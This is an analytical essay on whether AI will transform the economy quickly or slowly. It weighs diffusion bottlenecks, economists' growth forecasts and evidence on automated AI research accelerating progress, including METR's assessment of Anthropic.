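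Waymo stopped all freeway rides in its self-driving cars, although it says nobody was hurt. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company had offered these rides in five of its 13 operating areas. City rides continue.

People who expect slow automation can point out that Waymo's good average record didn't satisfy the regulator, which still found a known fault dangerous after the company had six months to fix it. After 17 years, Waymo's total driverless mileage is less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in a single year.

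People who expect fast automation can reply that the technology works. Waymo built a large business before its cars could handle every situation, and the ban covers only one type of road. Most of the 17 years came before today's AI. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think* reports that Waymo and its British competitor Wayve now train their cars in AI-generated simulations of unusual events. The next machines may therefore learn to cope with rare situations sooner.

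The case is probably too pessimistic for warehouses, where an employer can fence off a robot and stop it when something goes wrong. It's a better guide to nursing homes and building sites, where a rare mistake can kill someone.

### Why institutions might take decades

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor make the general argument for slow adoption in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish four stages: invention of new AI methods, innovation that turns those methods into products, adoption of the products by people and firms, and diffusion through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limit. Because the limits on the later stages come from outside the laboratory, Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative economic effects to take decades even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast.

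Safety concerns are one limit on how fast automation spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old, partly because it is hard to foresee how a complex model will fail. They cite a tool for detecting sepsis, sold by the health software company Epic, that did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly learned to detect sepsis that doctors had already found.

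Organisations also slow automation. Much of the knowledge a firm relies on exists only in its employees' heads, and privacy rules may stop AI companies from collecting it, so each industry or even each firm may have to work out for itself how to use AI. Some knowledge also requires experiments on people, such as tests of new drugs or economic policies, and societies won't let AI developers run these as fast as they like.

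Electricity is their main historical example. It did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. Factory owners gained little by using electric power in their existing plants. The large gains came when they redesigned buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained people.

Computers also took a long time to raise productivity growth. IBM launched its PC in 1981, but the information technology boom that raised US productivity growth came in the late 1990s. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that the boom added about 0.65 percentage points a year.

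### How quickly firms are adopting AI

About 40% of US adults were using generative AI within two years of its mass-market release, compared with 20% for the PC three years after its release. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the number of users is a poor measure of adoption, because most people used AI only occasionally. In August 2024, it assisted with between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours.

That figure is now well out of date. Spending gives a rough idea of how intensively customers use AI. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue is only about 0.1% of world output, and some of it comes from consumers. If that revenue kept tripling every year, it would reach 1% of world output in about two years and 10% in about four. Electricity and computers took decades to have comparable effects, so either this growth will slow sharply or the historical pattern is a poor guide to AI.

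Software firms, which adopted AI early, provide some evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Demirer and colleagues found that AI tools have raised developers' output of code far more than their number of releases. These firms resemble a factory that has bought electric motors but kept its old layout. The comparison also suggests that output could rise quickly once firms reorganise how they review and release code. That may take much less than 40 years, because nobody has to rebuild a factory.

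### Why AI could spread faster than earlier machines

An employer who buys a machine has to redesign the work around it. If AI is a new kind of labour, as Coey suggests, an employer could instead give it a job description, an email account and access to the same files as everyone else. Companies already know how to take on new staff, and thousands of copies could start on the same day. This is the best reason to doubt the comparison with electricity, but it assumes that AI can learn an unfamiliar business as a new employee does, and today's models are weak at this. With any less capable AI, the employer still has to do much of the reorganising.

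Automating remote work alone would also be valuable. An insurer or a software company could automate most of its employees' work without buying robots. Weak links would limit the effect on the whole economy, but not the profits of the firms that automated first.

Those profits push other firms to adopt AI too. A law firm that refuses can lose its clients to one that charges a tenth as much, and a start-up has no old procedures to reorganise. Competition is much weaker among hospitals, schools and government offices, which often don't lose customers when they're slow to adopt it. Competition also can't override a licensing rule or a freeway ban. Adoption could be very uneven, with some industries changing within a few years and others hardly at all.

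AI can speed up robotics too. *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that OpenAI's Astra, a general model not designed to control machines, taught itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a robotic arm. Alex Gajewski, who co-founded the robotics laboratory Pantograph, expects that in less than two years robots will be able to assemble copies of themselves. The Standard's *Chinese startup DexForce trains humanoid robots using virtual data to slash costs* describes a faster way to train robots, in which a company builds a digital copy of a workplace, trains a robot there and transfers the skills to a real machine.

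Simulated practice has limits, though. Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, compares robots trained this way to blind gymnasts, who perform a routine perfectly until they meet an unexpected kerb. Durability also takes time to prove. The robot maker Reflex wants the wires in its machines to survive at least 20 million bends, which takes about 230 days to test at one bend a second. Better AI can suggest a stronger wire, but engineers still have to test it physically.

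### Separating capability from diffusion

In a working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Karger and colleagues separated forecasts of what AI will be able to do from forecasts of its economic effects. They described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked for a growth forecast under each scenario.

In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenarios describe what AI can do, and Karger and colleagues told respondents to consider that regulation, social norms or integration problems could delay its use.

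| Group | Annual growth 2025–2029, rapid progress | Annual growth 2045–2049, rapid progress | Annual growth 2045–2049, overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.3% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| AI experts | 3.7% | 5.3% | 3.0% |
| Superforecasters | 3.7% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| General public | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.8% |

The economists' median forecasts imply that the US economy would be about 25% larger in 2050 under rapid AI progress than in their overall forecast. That is a big gain, but far smaller than the explosive growth Erdil expects after full automation. Economists most often said their overall forecasts stay close to past growth because new technology spreads slowly and unevenly, and they compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers.

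Slow adoption can't easily explain the forecast of 3.5% growth in the late 2040s under rapid progress. By then, firms would have had 15 to 20 years to adopt AI and robots that, by 2030, were already as cheap and reliable as people. Anyone who still expects 3.5% growth must think that adoption will take even longer or that something else will hold back the economy.

If progress is rapid, the economists expect care and service work to rise from 46% of the labour force to 57% by 2050, although robots could do much of it. One possible reason is that customers may prefer a human nurse or waiter even when a machine is just as good, which would limit automation even if robots improved.

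Economists were also much less certain about the rapid scenario than their medians suggest. The median economist gave a 10% chance that growth would exceed 7% a year in the late 2040s. Karger and colleagues finished the survey in February 2026, before much of this year's progress. But that progress is mostly evidence about how likely the rapid scenario is, and much less about how fast the economy would grow if it came true.

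## Whether AI research can remove the other bottlenecks

People who expect transformative AI soon give the same reply to nearly every bottleneck argument. They say AI companies only need to build AI that can do AI research, even if it can't run a café or repair a roof, because the systems it designs could work out how to learn from less data, make fewer mistakes and control robots. If this is right, most bottlenecks matter only if they also hold back AI research.

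### How the loop would work

Chips take years to plan and manufacture, but a company can use better software almost immediately. The fastest version of this argument therefore relies on software-only acceleration, a rapid speed-up driven by better algorithms while the stock of chips hardly grows. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe how this would happen. AI systems that can do research add to a company's research workforce, which produces better and more efficient AI. The same chips can then do more research, and the cycle repeats.

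Chan and colleagues, who include the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, estimate that one leading company's existing chips could run enough AI to do the work of at least millions of top researchers. This assumes that AI reaches expert level and costs about as much to run as it does today. By comparison, the leading companies employ thousands of human researchers.

But discoveries get harder to make once researchers have found the easy ones. Economists measure this with the return to research,

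*r* = *g*ₐ / *g*ᵣ,

where *g*ₐ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and *g*ᵣ is the growth rate of research effort. Suppose AI does all the research. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If *r* is above 1, doubling the research effort more than doubles efficiency, so progress keeps getting faster. If *r* is below 1, each round achieves less than the one before and progress slows.

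Chan and colleagues cite estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast within about 18 months of full automation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a rough value of 1, because efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. The available data aren't enough to determine whether *r* is above or below 1.

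Software-only acceleration also requires AI research to be easier to automate than work in general. Otherwise, the loop would start only once AI could already do most jobs. Researchers must also have enough chips for experiments and enough training data to keep progress from stalling.

### Erdil's objections

Erdil doubts both conditions. He thinks people underestimate a researcher's job when they reduce it to writing code and reasoning about results. Research also involves many messy details, so he expects it to be about as hard to automate as other remote work.

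He objects to the second condition because researchers have to test their ideas, which takes chips and data. He expects that if a company had vastly more researchers but the same number of chips, the shortage of chips would soon stop the acceleration. He also doubts that algorithms would keep improving nearly as fast if compute stopped growing, because many important improvements work only in large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues later found.

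In April 2025 Erdil put the chance of software-only acceleration over the next decade at about 10%. He defined it as algorithmic progress becoming ten times as fast for at least a few months in a row while the stock of chips no more than doubled. He also wrote that if his objections failed, the acceleration would be about as likely as not. These figures imply about a 20% chance that his objections fail, which is surprisingly low given that he called the arguments "not very strong". His definition is demanding, though, and a threefold acceleration would change many forecasts without meeting it.

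### How far researchers can replace chips

The economists' weak-link formula shows how much a shortage of chips could matter. Let *L* be the amount of research labour and *K* the compute available for experiments, and set both to 1 at the start. With equal weights, the pace of progress is

*P* = (½*L*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + ½*K*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ*−1)).

If *K* stays fixed and *σ* is below 1, even unlimited researchers can raise the pace by a factor of only 2^(*σ*/(1−*σ*)).

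| *σ* between researchers and compute | Pace with 10 times as many researchers | Pace with 1,000 times as many | Pace with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 2.7 times | 8 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 330 times | No limit |

Going from thousands of human researchers to millions of AI researchers is roughly a thousandfold increase. At *σ* = 0.5, that would only double the pace, and Erdil's tenfold acceleration would be impossible. A tenfold acceleration would take about 4,000 times as many researchers at *σ* = 0.8 and 100 times as many at *σ* = 1. If a company triples its experimental compute, the limit on the pace triples too, but then the acceleration no longer comes from software alone.

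The main attempt to estimate this *σ* is Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to such a price change by using far more compute per researcher, compute and researchers are good substitutes. On this basis, Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* at 2.58.

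They then measured compute by the number of experiments close to the size of the largest training run, because improving a huge model may require huge experiments. Such experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even though the price per FLOP fell. With this measure, the estimate of *σ* was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

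The main difference between the two estimates is therefore whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Small experiments can mislead researchers about what will work at full scale, but Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs. Better extrapolation methods might be among the first things automated researchers develop.

The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much compute most companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments used 90% of research and development compute and final training runs used 10%, which would make research compute nine times training compute. The size of this ratio wouldn't affect either estimate of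 *σ* if it had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

Whitfill and Wu conclude that, with *σ* below 1, software-only acceleration could become explosive only if each discovery made the next one easier to find. Human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If *σ* is above 1, an explosion is at least possible. The best available study therefore supports either conclusion, depending on which measure of compute is used.

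### How much of the research AI can do

The evidence about the first condition is better, and most of it comes from Anthropic. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic concedes that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

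Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much research output rises when researchers produce eight times as much code. If they used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, their output rises by a factor of about √8, or 2.8. His best guess is about 2.5, partly because AI may write longer code than people do for the same purpose. Overall progress speeds up less than researchers' output rises, because progress also depends on compute. Under one plausible weighting of labour and compute, a 2.8-fold rise in researchers' output speeds up progress by a factor of 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8.

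Kwa's calculation is also evidence about weak links within research. If coding and other research work were strict complements, researchers would have stopped writing code once more of it was useless, so code could not have grown eightfold. He concludes that *σ* between coding and the rest of a researcher's work is at least 0.5. Erdil's second objection concerns *σ* between researchers and chips, so this bound doesn't help answer it.

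Claude is very good at research tasks with a fixed goal and a clear score. Anthropic tests how much each new model can speed up a small training program. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the program 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that these speedups don't translate into faster training of real models.

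In another experiment, Claude agents worked on a safety problem in which a weak model supervises a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers had closed 23% in a week. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

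Deciding what to investigate is harder to automate. To test whether Claude can do it, Anthropic picked 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive direction. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, given the outcome of the session, then compared this suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for the best model five months earlier.

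These were moments when the researchers had chosen badly. At 127 moments when they had chosen well, Claude's suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Together, these results imply that Claude would match the researchers overall only if they chose badly at about 68% of such moments. Skilled researchers probably choose badly much less often. The rise from 51% to 64% is still evidence that models' research judgement is getting better, although the judge was a Claude model.

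Anthropic argues that judgement may matter less than people assume, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. AI now does some of this work with little supervision. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 1% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level human oversight in March 2026, and 26% in August. The remaining 74% may be harder to automate, and some of it could delay the rest. Code review has already become a bottleneck, because people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it.

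Erdil's first objection looks weaker than it did in 2025. AI has advanced much further in AI research than in managing shops and cafés. AI companies own the records of their research, understand the work and can often check the results by computer, advantages they lack in most other industries. But the objection still applies to choosing research directions, where the records and checks help less.

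### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had much better access to Anthropic's data than outsiders normally get. Its staff worked with the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They interviewed about 15 key employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

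Scores on Anthropic's own capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

METR attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it is very uncertain about that figure. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. But Erdil's second objection is about compute for experiments, and Tadepalli attributes much of Anthropic's faster progress to that kind of compute. AI's contribution may therefore have depended on a rapidly growing supply of chips, in which case the acceleration wasn't software-only.

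METR also cautions that the index focuses on checkable tasks and that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. It is even less certain how the speed-up carries over to broader, less clearly specified work. Epoch AI found a similar acceleration of about 90% in April 2024, when reasoning models were emerging and companies were turning to reinforcement learning. This suggests that a new training method can nearly double the pace without AI doing the research. However, METR may have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had recently risen further.

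Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. METR's staff disagreed about parts of the assessment, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. They saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but they had changed their minds about bottlenecks several times and weren't confident.

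Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In informal polls, those using its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these polls very weak evidence. In a 2025 experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

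### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Doubling the pace would still be far from an explosion. Using a model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would keep speeding up without more people or chips only if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index made research at least 15% more productive. At that rate, productivity would double about every five points.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain from the fourfold productivity increase that Anthropic's staff had reported in the spring. Claude had improved by about 16 points since early 2025, so each point raised productivity by about 9% (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Even this is probably too high, because the staff's estimate is probably too high and people's labour is only part of research. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the most recent models may have added more per point than the early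 ones. They conclude that the feedback wasn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but was getting stronger.

Anthropic has its own threshold for AI-driven acceleration, which it can meet through either observed or expected progress. In April it said that the effect of AI was well short of a sustained doubling of its overall pace. In an amended securities filing on November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold already. Anthropic's announcement is partly a forecast, so it adds little evidence that the loop is already working.

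### Where the delay would go

If AI automated its own research, it could remove some bottlenecks completely. The most obvious candidates are problems with the models themselves, such as forgetting what they learn on the job or needing thousands of times as much text as a person reads. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI built to improve benchmark scores might discover algorithms that learn from few examples and keep learning after deployment. Such algorithms would let AI learn many jobs for which good training data are scarce.

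Slow feedback would be harder to remove. If business decisions take a year to show results, an algorithm that needed 5 rounds of practice instead of 60 would cut the wait from 60 years to 5, but each round would still take a year. Training runs can take three months or more, which could slow the loop even inside an AI company.

Physical work would also still take time. Better AI could design robots and control them more skilfully, which might quickly overcome the present lack of useful robots. Companies would then have to build them, and making 100 million would take until early 2032 even if output quadrupled every year. Anthropic expects limits outside the laboratory to determine how quickly most people feel the effects. It points out that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward.

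Software-only acceleration would therefore mainly change forecasts for remote work. If it happened in the next few years, Erdil's date of about 2045 would probably be much too late, because remote work needs no robots and better training might provide most of the missing abilities. Forecasts of economic growth would change less. The economists who expected 3.5% growth under rapid AI progress had already assumed very capable AI by 2030, so reaching that point sooner wouldn't remove their reasons for expecting slow growth afterwards.

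AI research could also speed up without speeding up progress in other abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The feedback loop in AI research requires only the narrow ones, so the broad ones could lag behind if companies lack the data to train them.

To find out whether this is happening, researchers could compare how fast AI companies' algorithms improve with how fast their models improve at messy work they weren't specifically trained for, such as running a business for several months. If both speed up, automated research is removing the other bottlenecks, but if only algorithmic progress speeds up, the delay has moved to data, physical work or institutions. METR's assessment covers well-specified tasks, so it can't yet distinguish these cases.

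Measuring whether chips limit research would take a different test. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice the compute, or both. But doubling is too small a change to settle the question. With equal weights, twice as many researchers would raise the pace of research 1.33-fold at *σ* = 0.5 and 1.41-fold at *σ* = 1, and no manager can guess that accurately. Ten times as many would raise it 1.8-fold or 3.2-fold, respectively. A company could plausibly detect that difference by giving some teams ten times as much AI labour while holding their compute for experiments fixed.
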